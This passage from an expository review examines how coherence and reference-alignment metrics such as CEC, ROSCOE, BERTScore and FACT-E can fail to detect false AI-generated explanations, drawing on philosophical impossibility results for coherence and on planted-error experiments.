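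Distillation makes this situation more likely, because GPT-4's explanations serve as both the training targets and the references. Muhebwa and Osman suggest several training objectives, including minimising the cosine distance between the embeddings of the teacher's and the student's explanations, which is close to maximising CEC. In practice, they trained the students to predict the teacher's text word by word. CEC therefore largely measures how well the student imitates the teacher. If GPT-4 consistently makes a mistake, a student that has learned the mistake gets a higher score for repeating it.

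### One false sentence among ten

Even a true reference leaves room for errors, because CEC is an average. Take a reference of ten sentences and a candidate that copies nine of them exactly. The candidate falsifies the tenth, but the false sentence still has a cosine of 0.90 with the original. The average is the same in both directions:

$$\mathrm{CEC}=\frac{9\times 1+0.90}{10}=0.99.$$

The false sentence lowers the score by 0.01. In a random sample of 100 explanations, Muhebwa and Osman found a mean CEC of 0.908 and a standard deviation of 0.017, so the drop is smaller than the ordinary variation between explanations. An evaluator could see the drop by comparing the true and falsified versions, but normally has only one version, and a score of 0.99 gives no reason to doubt it.

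More generally, if a candidate falsifies *k* of *n* sentences, each false sentence keeps a cosine of *c* with the original, and the rest match perfectly, then

$$\mathrm{CEC}=1-\frac{k(1-c)}{n}.$$

If *c* is 0.90, a candidate with all ten sentences falsified would score 0.90. Muhebwa and Osman report lower averages for two of their three student models, TinyLlama (0.895) and Gemma (0.860).

The result depends on the assumed cosine. One false sentence in ten would lower CEC by a full standard deviation only if its cosine fell to 0.83. A false sentence lowers the score more in a shorter explanation, so with five sentences a fall to 0.90 is enough. Even ROSCOE's Missing Step score, which uses the lowest match, depends on how far the cosine falls when a sentence becomes false.

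An average works for something that comes in degrees, such as how much of the reference an explanation covers, but less well for the truth of a causal chain, where each step depends on the one before and a single false link can leave the outcome unexplained. The false sentence might also be the verdict. A student could reproduce all of GPT-4's reasoning about a climate claim but conclude that the evidence refutes the claim, when the verdict in the reference is that the evidence supports it. Most readers would call that explanation wrong, even if it scored 99%.

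### Order and direction

Shuffling the sentences leaves CEC unchanged, even when the new order makes a true explanation false. If we move the last sentence of the polar bear reference to the middle, the explanation reads: "Polar bears hunt seals from sea ice. Fewer cubs then survive, and these populations shrink. When the ice melts earlier in the year, some populations of bears have less time to hunt and go longer without food." This order implies that fewer cubs survive because the bears hunt seals. CEC is still 1, because every sentence is an exact copy of one in the reference.

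The reversal, in which hungry bears melt the ice, is a slightly different case because it changes the order of events within a sentence. Whether that affects the score depends on the embedding model. The simplest sentence embeddings are averages of word vectors. For a sentence of *L* words with vectors **w**₁ to **w**_L,

$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\mathbf{w}_k.$$

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so "ice loss causes hunger" and "hunger causes ice loss" have the same embedding, and their cosine is exactly 1. Newer models give each word a vector that depends on its context, so the cosine can fall below 1. Experiments are needed to show how far it falls, but the two sentences still have the same words and the same topic.

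This table adds the reordered text to the earlier candidates and applies CEC to all four. The cosines below 1 are invented.

| Candidate | Reference sentence 1 | Reference sentence 2 | Reference sentence 3 | CEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (true) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Flood story (false) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Reversal (false) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Reordering (false) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

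The ranking doesn't depend much on the invented numbers. If the reversed sentence has a cosine of *c* with the original, the reversal scores (2 + *c*)/3. At *c* = 0.90, the paraphrase would need an average match above 0.967 to score higher. Even if *c* were 0.70, it would need an average match above 0.90.

The false candidates have this advantage because they copy two of the three sentences word for word. A model that made the same mistake in its own words would not have it. However, student models trained on a teacher's text often reuse its phrases, so the comparison is less unfair than it might seem.

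### Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence

Muhebwa and Osman base CEC on a theory by the philosopher Paul Thagard. In Thagard's *Explanatory coherence*, which appeared in 1989, the theory covers both how scientists accept or reject hypotheses and how people reason in everyday life. It has seven principles, which Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, restates and defends:

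- Symmetry: if one proposition coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first.
- Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and with any other hypotheses that help to explain it. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
- Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar evidence cohere.
- Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
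- Contradiction: contradictory propositions "incohere", meaning that they resist fitting together.
- Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same thing also incohere, unless some explanation connects them.
- Acceptability: whether to accept a proposition depends on how well it coheres with the rest.

Thagard's program ECHO applies these principles to a network of propositions. It places a positive link between propositions that cohere and a negative link between those that don't. An evidence unit, whose activation is always 1, is linked to the propositions that report observations. Activation spreads through the links until the values stop changing, and each proposition ends with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted).

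In the polar bear case, shorter hunting seasons and flooded dens both explain why fewer cubs survive, so the two hypotheses would compete. The flood hypothesis also depends on the sea rising when floating ice melts. If the network contained measurements that contradict this, the negative links would push the flood hypothesis towards rejection.

Unlike Thagard's theory, CEC does not represent explanation, contradiction, competition or data. It treats its two texts symmetrically, but they are two versions of the same explanation, whereas Thagard's symmetry holds between propositions within one system.

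Because of that symmetry, ECHO can also fail to distinguish a causal statement from its reverse. Its links have no direction, so it places the same positive link between the two propositions whether a user enters that early melting explains hunger or that hunger explains early melting. In a larger network the two versions would usually differ, because ECHO also links hypotheses that jointly explain something, but with only two propositions even the full theory doesn't separate them.

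#### Coherent stories can be false

Philosophers have long objected to using coherence as a sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two versions of the objection. The first, the isolation objection, is that coherence is internal to a set of beliefs, so it is unclear how it could indicate anything about the world outside them. The argument about inputs is essentially this objection applied to a computer program. The second, the alternative systems objection, is that for any coherent set of beliefs, we can conceive of another that is equally coherent but incompatible with it. Since they can't both be true, coherence isn't enough to show that a set of beliefs is true.

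Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, accepts that coherent theories are often false. The best example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed escaped from things as they burned. The theory also explained rusting and breathing, and it dominated chemistry for most of the eighteenth century, until Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced it in the 1780s. An explanation of fire in terms of phlogiston could be clear, consistent and well connected, and account for most of what its readers had observed.

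### When agreement is evidence

Coherence can still count in favour of a claim under the right conditions. The standard example, from the philosopher C. I. Lewis in 1946, is a group of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each account alone is weak evidence, but the witnesses would be very unlikely to agree if the story were false.

Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.10 before anyone speaks, and each witness is twice as likely to assert it when it is true as when it is false. Each report then doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 9. One report raises the probability to 0.18, two raise it to 0.31, five to 0.78, and ten to 0.99.

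The calculation requires the witnesses to be independent, so that each report depends only on the facts and not on the other reports. If nine of the ten witnesses just repeated the first, the probability would stay at 0.18. Each witness must also have some credibility. If the witnesses were as likely to make the claim when it was false as when it was true, each report would multiply the odds by 1, and the probability would stay at 0.10 however many of them agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a proof, for two witnesses, that independent reports remain useless in combination if each is useless alone.

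The sentences in a generated explanation are not independent evidence, because one model wrote them all and wrote each new sentence to fit the previous ones. If the first of ten sentences contains a false premise, the other nine will tend to agree with it. Agreement between a student and its teacher is weak evidence for the same reason, since the student learned from the teacher's explanations.

#### Two impossibility results

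*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) shows that no ranking of sets of reports by coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even when the witnesses are independent and credible, provided that the ranking covers every set and depends only on the probabilities of the propositions.

Their example has two sets of three propositions, and a different witness reports each proposition. The table shows the probability, before the reports, that none, one, two or all three of the propositions are false. The last two columns show the probability, after the reports, that all three are true, at two levels of reliability *r*. At *r* = 0.9, a witness is ten times as likely to report a proposition if it is true as if it is false. At *r* = 0.5, it is only twice as likely.

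| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | After reports, *r* = 0.9 | After reports, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

If *aᵢ* is the prior probability that exactly *i* propositions are false, the last two columns come from

$$P(\text{all true}\mid\text{reports})=\frac{a_0}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}a_i(1-r)^i}.$$

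With highly reliable witnesses, the main alternative to "all true" is that one witness made a mistake, which is less likely in set B. With less reliable witnesses, two mistakes become a serious possibility, and set B has a 0.70 prior probability of exactly two false propositions, so set A becomes the one more likely to be true. Whichever set we call more coherent is therefore less likely to be true at one of the two reliability levels, A at *r* = 0.9 and B at *r* = 0.5. Both sets have the same prior probability of being entirely true, so a difference in that prior can't be the cause.

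Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler case, in which two independent witnesses make exactly the same claim. Each witness is either fully reliable or completely unreliable, and nobody knows which. Reliable witnesses make the claim only if it is true. Unreliable ones make it with a probability equal to its prior probability *h*, whatever the facts. If *r* now stands for the probability that a witness is reliable, the probability of the claim after both reports is

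$$h^{*}=\frac{\left(h+r(1-h)\right)^2}{h+r^2(1-h)}.$$

With *r* at 0.05, this gives 0.21 for a claim with a prior of 0.10 and 0.37 for one with a prior of 0.30. With *r* at 0.60, the claim with the lower prior gets the higher result, 0.97 against 0.94. This happens because two unreliable witnesses would rarely make the same improbable claim by chance, so if reliable witnesses are common enough, such agreement is strong evidence that both are reliable.

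If a measure of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the propositions, its value here depends only on *h*. If it gives the two claims different values, it ranks them wrongly at some level of reliability. The same holds for any two priors below 0.5, and Olsson extends the proof to show that any measure whose values vary must rank some pair of claims wrongly. The only measures that avoid this give every such agreement the same value, so they don't help in judging which agreement to believe.

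Bovens and Hartmann assume that the prior probability of the whole set is fixed, while Olsson lets it vary and fixes only the chance that a witness is reliable. Olsson also points out that the earlier proof doesn't rule out a measure that rates sets A and B as equally coherent.

The two theorems matter for interpreting CEC scores, although they aren't about CEC itself, which compares embeddings and uses no probabilities of propositions. They show that a more coherent explanation may not be more likely to be true, even with an ideal measure of coherence and ideal witnesses. So even if an evaluator is right that an explanation with a CEC of 0.91 is more coherent than one at 0.89, it doesn't follow that the first is more likely to be true.

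#### How defenders of coherence reply

Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, suggest several ways around both results. Some philosophers dispute what the proofs keep fixed when they vary coherence. Bovens and Hartmann themselves doubt the assumption that any two sets are comparable, since asking which of two complicated sets is more coherent may be meaningless. A rule with exceptions can also still be useful. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases for almost all the established measures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

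These replies keep the idea that coherence helps in favourable circumstances. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, even define coherence as a property that, other things being equal, raises our confidence in information from independent and partly reliable sources. But that definition gives more support to comparing several independent explanations of an event than to scoring a single explanation for how well its sentences fit together.

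Thagard answers the isolation objection with data priority. In his theory, observations start with some credibility, so coherence does not have to create it from nothing. He argues that we know from experience that our observations are usually right, so we should believe them unless we have good reason not to. The network can still reject an observation that fits badly with everything else.

This is a good answer for a theory of how to choose between hypotheses, but it supports the argument about inputs. A metric with data priority would take the observations as a further input, so it would no longer measure internal coherence. CEC instead gives priority to the reference, which GPT-4 wrote after reading the evidence. The reference is still an interpretation of the observations, and CEC never compares the two.

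Thagard also proposes that a coherent theory is probably at least approximately true if it explains more and more facts over time and scientists find the deeper mechanism behind it. The germ theory of disease passes this test because biologists can now explain how viruses enter and disrupt cells, while phlogiston theory fails because nobody found an underlying mechanism for it. Thagard generalises from the history of science and allows for exceptions. Applying the test requires following a theory through years of new evidence, which a program can't do by reading one explanation.

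Thagard rejects the probabilistic approach behind the impossibility results, partly because it requires large numbers of conditional probabilities that nobody has. Olsson replies that Thagard's own work shows how to translate between the two approaches, at least in principle, so the same limits probably apply to both. A more immediate problem for CEC is that, as Olsson notes, Thagard said it wasn't clear how to define the degree of coherence of a set of propositions. ECHO gives a value to each proposition, not a single score to the whole explanation.

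### When a high score does carry information about truth

Alignment metrics can detect some false explanations. Their scores can be very informative about whether an explanation is true, depending on the reference and the method of comparison.

If the reference is true and the comparison identifies entailment and contradiction correctly, then any generated sentence that the reference implies is true, and any sentence that it contradicts is false. A sentence it neither implies nor contradicts could be true or false. To judge that sentence, we also need to know whether the reference is complete. If the reference names every important cause, an explanation that adds another important cause is wrong.

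The flood story shows why completeness matters. The polar bear reference doesn't mention dens, so it doesn't contradict the claim that the sea floods them. An evaluator can reject the claim only by assuming that the reference would include flooded dens if they mattered, or by checking another source.

An entailment model could reasonably label a reversed causal claim neutral rather than contradictory. "Early melting leaves the bears hungry" doesn't strictly contradict "hungry bears make the ice melt early", because two things can sometimes cause each other. The comparison therefore needs an explicit rule that a causal link in the reference excludes its reverse, like the one Koupaee and colleagues use.

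When the reference is true, even CEC should give a low score to an explanation about something else entirely, and it should usually lower the score of an explanation that leaves out most of the mechanism. It is weak at detecting errors that leave most of the text in place, like those in the reversal and the flood story.

A better comparison method can't make up for a doubtful reference. Suppose a reference has ten sentences, each with a 99% chance of being true, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole reference is true is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a perfect copy has the same chance of being entirely true. If the chance for each sentence is 95%, the chance for the whole text falls to about 0.60, but the copy's CEC is 1 in both cases.

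Mathematics is the main exception to the rule that internal checks can't establish truth. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, without using outside sources. If every step passes, the conclusion follows from the axioms. Mathematicians have agreed on those axioms, so no further observation is needed. People still need to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

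A proof checker requires a justification for every step, whereas Self-Consistency, a coherence metric, requires only that no two steps conflict. The checker also doesn't take an average, so it rejects a proof even if only one step in a million is invalid.

An explanation of why polar bears are declining relies on observations rather than agreed axioms. Its premises include when the ice melts, how long the bears go without food and how many cubs survive. A checker could confirm that the conclusion follows from those premises, but finding out whether they are true requires field data.

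## Experiments that plant known errors

The formulas show that CEC can miss a false sentence, but not how easily real metrics miss one. To find out, researchers insert an error into a text they trust and check whether the score falls. If the score stays the same or rises, the metric has missed the error. Researchers don't need human raters to establish this, because they already know what is wrong with the text.

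That reasoning holds only if the edit makes the text wrong. Swapping two steps is harmless when neither depends on the other. Golovneva and colleagues ran into this problem with ProofWriter, a dataset of logic puzzles in which a solver can often combine the facts and rules in a different order and still reach the correct answer.

A drop in score after an error is planted is weaker evidence than no change, because the drop may come from the new wording rather than the error. Replacing "fewer cubs survive" with "fewer young survive" would also lower many scores, although both statements are true. A good test therefore compares the false edit with a harmless one, or at least starts from a true text that already differs from the reference.

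### Perfect scores in the ROSCOE tests

For their 2022 tests of ROSCOE, Golovneva and colleagues took trusted step-by-step explanations from six datasets of science questions, common-sense questions, logic puzzles and mathematics, and altered half of them. They had twelve rules for doing so. Eight can apply to any kind of text:

- repeat a step
- remove a step
- shuffle all the steps
- swap two steps
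- negate a step
- insert a step from another explanation
- add a grammatical mistake
- replace a name

The other four replace or shuffle the numbers or operations in a calculation. Somers' *D* then measured how well each metric ranked the unaltered explanations above the altered ones.

With a reference available, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore all reached a *D* of 1.0 on all six datasets, taking each metric's best result across the error types. This is surprising for ROUGE-1, which gave the reversed polar bear explanation a perfect score.

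The paper's appendix explains why. The unaltered explanations were the references themselves, so each metric gave them the maximum score. An altered explanation that scored even slightly lower ranked below all of them. Suppose an explanation has five steps, and the negated step still has a cosine of 0.98 with the original. Reasoning Alignment, the ROSCOE score that averages the best matches of the generated steps, rescales this to 0.99 and gives the whole explanation 0.998. That counts as a complete success, because every unaltered explanation scores exactly 1.

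In practice, a true explanation is almost never a word-for-word copy of the reference. If it scores 0.90, an evaluator would have no reason to suspect the false one that scores 0.998.

The test is more useful for finding errors that leave a score unchanged. The table shows the results for EntailmentBank, the dataset of entailment trees for science questions. The two ROSCOE scores use a standard sentence embedding model.

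| Planted error | ROUGE-1 | Reasoning Alignment | Missing Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repeated | 1.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Step removed | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| All steps shuffled | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Two steps swapped | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Step inserted from elsewhere | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Step negated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Name replaced | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The pattern follows from the formulas. Reasoning Alignment depends only on whether each generated step has a close match in the reference. If steps are repeated, removed or reordered, every remaining step is still an exact copy of a reference step, so the average match score stays at 1. Negation changes a step's wording, so its match is no longer exact.

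This experiment didn't include CEC, but we can work out most of its results. Its coverage half would fall whenever a step was missing, so its *D* for removed steps should be close to 1. Its *D* would be 0 for repeated, shuffled and swapped steps, because each sentence in both texts would still have a perfect match.

ROUGE-L, which depends on word order, had a *D* of 1.0 for both kinds of reordering. But on the MATH dataset of competition problems, all three versions of ROUGE had a *D* of 0 when the error was a changed operation, probably because common ROUGE programs discard symbols, which makes "20 + 5" and "20 − 5" identical.

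BLEURT did much worse than ROUGE on EntailmentBank, with a *D* of 0.64 for negated steps and 0.17 for replaced names. It predicts a rating instead of measuring overlap, so exact copies don't all get the same maximum score. It therefore benefited less from the experiment's design than the other metrics did.

### The same errors without a reference

Golovneva and colleagues also ran the tests without a reference, comparing each explanation with the source text, which removes the problem of exact copies. One dataset, EQASC, contains common-sense questions such as where water is likely to form beads. In the trusted explanation, beads form when water vapour condenses, and moisture condenses wherever surfaces are cold.

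The relevant score averages the best match between each step and the source text. With all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used embedding model, its *D* was 0.084 for negated steps and −0.243 for replaced names. If there are no ties, a metric ranks (1 + *D*)/2 of the pairs correctly. That is 54% for negation, barely better than guessing, and 38% for replaced names, where the altered explanation usually scored higher. The score does poorly on negation because a false statement such as "Beads of water do not form when vapour condenses" is about as close to a question about beads of water as the true statement is.

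Golovneva and colleagues then fine-tuned an embedding model to place trusted explanations closer to the source text than altered ones. On EQASC, this raised *D* for negated steps to 0.907, which means 95% of pairs were ranked correctly. For replaced names, *D* was still −0.118, or 44% ranked correctly.

Training did improve the results for negation, but the training examples came from the same datasets as the test and contained the same kinds of planted error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an embedding model can learn to detect errors beyond the kinds it was trained on. Even after training on replaced names, the model did no better than chance at detecting them on EQASC.

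An entailment model is the obvious alternative for detecting negated steps. The table compares the two approaches on the five datasets that include such steps. The last column gives the ROSCOE score based on the step most likely to contradict the source text.

| Dataset | Standard embeddings | Fine-tuned embeddings | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQASC (common sense) | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
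| EntailmentBank (science) | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The entailment model was not trained on planted errors, yet it beat the fine-tuned embeddings on EntailmentBank's science questions. It was far weaker on logic and mathematics. Explaining why polar bears are declining is more like answering the science questions, so an entailment model would probably help there.

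When Golovneva and colleagues removed a step from the EQASC explanations, the Self-Consistency score, which checks for conflicts between steps, had a *D* of −0.71, so the incomplete explanations usually scored higher than the complete ones. An explanation with fewer steps has fewer pairs of steps that could conflict.

These results also show that a pass mark chosen for one dataset may not work for another. Within a single dataset, the scores of altered and unaltered explanations were often well separated. But for one measure of similarity between the whole explanation and its source, a cut-off of about 0.95 that caught repeated steps in EntailmentBank would have flagged almost everything in EQASC, including the sound explanations.

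### A fairer comparison between two human texts

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, avoided the exact-copy problem by using two human texts. For translation, they scored one human translation against another of the same source, then altered the first and scored it again. The unaltered translation therefore starts with an imperfect score, as a good explanation would. They did the same with news summaries, but not with explanations.

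The tests included deleting words, negating sentences, and switching names, nouns or whole sentences. A metric failed a test if its average score wasn't lower for the altered texts than for the originals. When the researchers increased the damage in stages, the average also had to fall at each stage.

Most metrics passed most of these tests. The blind spots that He and colleagues list don't include negation or swapping nouns within a text, which is the edit most like reversing cause and effect.

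Surprisingly, BERTScore's combined score didn't fall when He et al. truncated summaries by cutting off the end. As they removed more of a summary, recall fell, but precision rose and cancelled out the drop. They suggest that different summaries of the same article are most alike at the beginning, so truncation removes the words that match least well.

The same thing could happen with CEC. Suppose an explanation and its reference have three sentences each, with best matches of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70 in both directions, so CEC is 0.833. If the model leaves out the explanation's last sentence, the support half rises to 0.90. The last reference sentence must then match one of the remaining two, say at 0.55, so the coverage half falls to 0.783. The omission therefore raises CEC slightly, to 0.842.

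Other failures came from how a particular metric works. MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, and its usual version represents each text by what GPT-2 computes at the final token. Replacing ten tokens with random ones at the start of every text lowered the score only from 0.961 to 0.949, while doing the same at the end lowered it to 0.005.

UniEval scores a summary by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about it. He et al. replaced the summaries with a statement that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. The statement contained no information about the article, but its overall UniEval score was 0.905, compared with 0.864 for the human summaries. The ROUGE-L score, by contrast, fell from 0.286 to 0.126.

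In another of their tests, a language model replaced words in a translation one at a time, so that it gradually drifted from its source. In one example, the original blamed a state government for its share of responsibility, and the altered version blamed the federal government for its failure. COMET-QE, a metric that compares a translation with its source and uses no reference, scored the altered version 18.6% higher. The missed error is especially relevant to explanations because it changes who was to blame.

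#### What a pass means

A metric can pass these tests and still be of little use for judging one explanation, because with a thousand texts even a very small fall in the average score is easy to detect.

In the earlier example, one false sentence in ten lowers CEC by 0.01. If the scores of sound and falsified explanations are both normally distributed, with averages 0.01 apart and the standard deviation of 0.017 that Muhebwa and Osman reported, the difference between one randomly chosen score from each group has a standard deviation of 0.017 × √2, or 0.024. The sound explanation would then score higher in about 66% of pairs, which is a *D* of 0.32. CEC would pass He and colleagues' negation test but rank about a third of the pairs wrongly.

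### Negation, numbers and names

How far the score falls therefore matters more than whether it falls. BERTScore's developers had already given examples of factual errors that their metric penalises too little, such as "Monday" instead of "Tuesday". The two words have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, but the difference could matter in a timetable or an alibi.

Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, measured how strongly several metrics respond to such errors. In their opening example, BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, gives 0.67 to a sentence that denies the reference. They then used DEMETR, a collection of translations with planted errors. It reports a sensitivity for each type of error, and a higher value means a larger fall in the score. The second column below is the cosine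 similarity from all-mpnet-base-v2, the embedding model also used in the EQASC results.

| Planted error | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Same model after negation training | BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Words shuffled | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

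In the top row, with the standard embedding model, negating a sentence had only a seventh of the effect of replacing the text with an unrelated one, and changing a number had about a hundredth. A student explanation that said the bear population had fallen by 5% instead of 50% would probably lose almost none of its score.

Shuffling the words had only a fifth of the effect of unrelated text, even though it usually destroys the meaning. This suggests word order has little weight in these embeddings, which would make reversed causes hard to detect. The evidence is indirect, because a shuffled sentence, unlike one with cause and effect reversed, is ungrammatical.

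To fix the problem with negation, Anschütz and colleagues built a dataset of about 69,000 sentence pairs. Half paired a sentence with its negation or another contradiction, and half paired a sentence with a true paraphrase. The paraphrases stop the model from learning that any difference in wording is an error. After training, sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and sensitivity to antonyms more than tripled.

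As with ROSCOE, the training mostly helped with the errors it covered. Sensitivity to changed numbers stayed close to zero, and sensitivity to replaced names fell. The model also became worse at some uses of embeddings. Its average score on 20 search tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1. On SciFact, which involves finding research papers relevant to a scientific claim, its score fell from 65.6 to 30.8.

Using embeddings for both search and scoring may create a conflict. A search for evidence on whether sea ice is declining should find papers that deny the decline as well as papers that confirm it, so the embeddings of a claim and its denial need to be close, whereas a metric needs them to be far apart. One embedding model may not do both well, which is a reason to use a separate entailment model for contradictions.

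These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and newer embedding models could behave differently. Anyone who computes CEC can test their own model with little effort by writing four variants of a few dozen reference sentences: one negated, one reversed, one renumbered and one true paraphrase. If the false versions have higher cosines with the originals than the paraphrases do, the metric will tend to score a false explanation that copies the reference's wording above a true one that rewords it.

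### Explanations written for the wrong answer

Edits like these produce artificial texts. A model that has a fact wrong builds the whole paragraph around the mistake, rather than inserting "not" into an otherwise correct one. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, imitated this more closely by planting the error in the conclusion and letting a model write the rest.

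The researchers used causal questions from the COPA and e-CARE datasets, each with one right and one wrong answer. GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 wrote an explanation for each answer as "if–then" steps with the assumptions behind them. The researchers then tested whether they could use features of the text to identify the explanation for the right answer, which guessing would do half the time.

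Suppose the question is why fewer polar bear cubs survived, and the wrong answer is that tourists photographed the bears. A model could write: "If tourists photograph bears, the bears become nervous. If bears become nervous, they hunt less. If they hunt less, fewer cubs survive." Each step leads to the next, and the last one is true.

The first feature was logical consistency, which here meant that the conclusion had to follow from the premise and the explanation, a stricter test than the absence of contradictions. GPT-3.5 translated each explanation into rules for Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver used them to try to derive the conclusion from the premise. The explanation about tourists would pass even if nervous bears don't hunt less, because its three rules connect the photographs to the cubs.

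This check picked the right explanation 51% to 55% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. On 500 questions, the number Dalal and colleagues sampled from e-CARE, guessing would score between about 46% and 54% in 19 cases out of 20. The models were good at inventing whatever premises they needed to make the wrong answer follow.

The other features were more informative.

| Feature | What it measures | Right explanation picked |
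|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether the solver can derive the conclusion | 51–55% |
| Proof depth | number of rules in the derivation (fewer is better) | 53–67% |
| Concept drift | nouns that appear in neither the premise nor the conclusion (fewer is better) | 57–67% |
| Stepwise coherence | how strongly each "if" entails its "then" | 56–66% |
| Hedging | words such as "probably" and "might" (fewer is better) | 56–70% |
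| All combined | a weighted sum of the features | 70–77% |
| People | their choice between the same two explanations | 90–100% |

Stepwise coherence uses an entailment model, which might give a low score to "if tourists photograph bears, the bears become nervous" because the conclusion is far from certain. If so, stepwise coherence partly checks plausibility, which may be why it beats the solver.

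It is also an average, so it has the same weakness as CEC. An explanation with four steps that have entailment scores of 0.95 and a fifth that has 0.10 averages 0.78, which is higher than an explanation with five mediocre steps at 0.75. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge this problem, particularly for long explanations. They also note that a model can produce explanations that are logically consistent but factually incorrect, and that their method doesn't compare the statements with established facts.

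Hedging was the best single predictor overall, but it reflects the model's confidence rather than the truth. The model had to defend both answers in this experiment and probably often rated the wrong one as less likely, so it wrote "might" more often in that explanation. A model that rated the wrong answer as more likely could easily hedge about the right one instead. Training a model to sound confident could also remove the signal without making any explanation more accurate.

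The combined score of up to 77% is clearly better than chance but still means choosing the wrong explanation in nearly a quarter of cases. The weights came from examples with known answers, so even this method needed some outside information about what was true. The researchers themselves reached 90% to 100%, and they could use everything they knew about the world.

### Planting errors to grade an explanation

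*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes planted errors part of the metric itself, whereas the experiments described so far used them to test a metric. The motivation was a concern that language models tend to rate their own reasoning highly, whether it is sound or flawed.

FACT-E cuts a chain of reasoning at some point and keeps the opening. A language model then writes a different continuation that contains a deliberate error, such as a missing step or a wrong operation. The model compares the two versions and chooses the better one. Sun and colleagues repeat this for different cuts and different kinds of error, and record how often the original wins. For a chain with *L* steps and a set *E* of error types, the score is

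$$F=\frac{\text{comparisons that the original wins}}{|E|\,(L-1)}.$$

A chain with four steps has three places to cut. With two kinds of error there are six comparisons, and if the original wins five of them, *F* is 0.83.

The comparison is meant to cancel out the model's bias. Both versions share the same opening and come from a language model, so the model's preference for its own style shouldn't favour either. Sun and colleagues call *F* a measure of faithfulness, meaning that the steps are correct and depend on one another. *F* doesn't measure whether the chain matches how the model actually reached its answer.

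FACT-E multiplies *F* by a second score, which estimates how confident the model is that the chain leads to the right answer. In one example, a right-angled triangle has a side of length 7 opposite an angle whose sine is 0.7. A correct chain finds that the longest side is 10 and the remaining side is √51, and scores 0.998. Another chain confuses those two sides, answers 10, and scores 0. In a second example, the question is the value of 1 raised to an enormous power. One chain reaches the correct answer but includes an irrelevant remark about raising numbers to the power of 0, and scores 0.596.

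Sun and colleagues also tested FACT-E by having models write several chains per question and using it to select one. On 500 competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini answered 86.6% correctly with FACT-E's full version, compared with 78.7% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On easier school mathematics, its accuracy was slightly lower with the full version, at 91.8% against 92.4%. The full version was the best or second-best method in eight of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

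These improvements are in the answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the reasoning. Beating a version with a planted error also doesn't show that the original is free of errors. The flood story about polar bears, for example, would probably beat a version with a missing step. Rejecting the story altogether requires knowing that melting sea ice barely changes the sea level, and the planted errors don't provide that knowledge.

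### Which errors occur in practice

Researchers choose which errors to plant, so the results depend on their choices. He and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic errors don't cover real ones well. A test can show that a metric fails to detect a wrongly negated sentence, for example, but not how often models make this error in their explanations.

Besides planting errors, Golovneva and colleagues had experts mark mistakes in 965 pieces of reasoning that language models had written. The experts found repetition in only 10 of them (1%) and a missing step in 396 (41%).

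The ROSCOE scores have the opposite strengths. Without a reference, the scores designed to detect repetition, one of the rarest errors, perfectly separated altered from unaltered explanations on EQASC. But no reference-free score consistently identified missing steps, the most common error, across the datasets.

The mix of errors can greatly change the overall result. Suppose a metric catches 95% of repeated steps and 10% of missing ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, it would catch 52.5% of the errors. In the real output, which had 10 repeated steps and 396 missing ones, it would catch about 49 of the 406, or 12%.

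## Studies of explanations that models actually wrote

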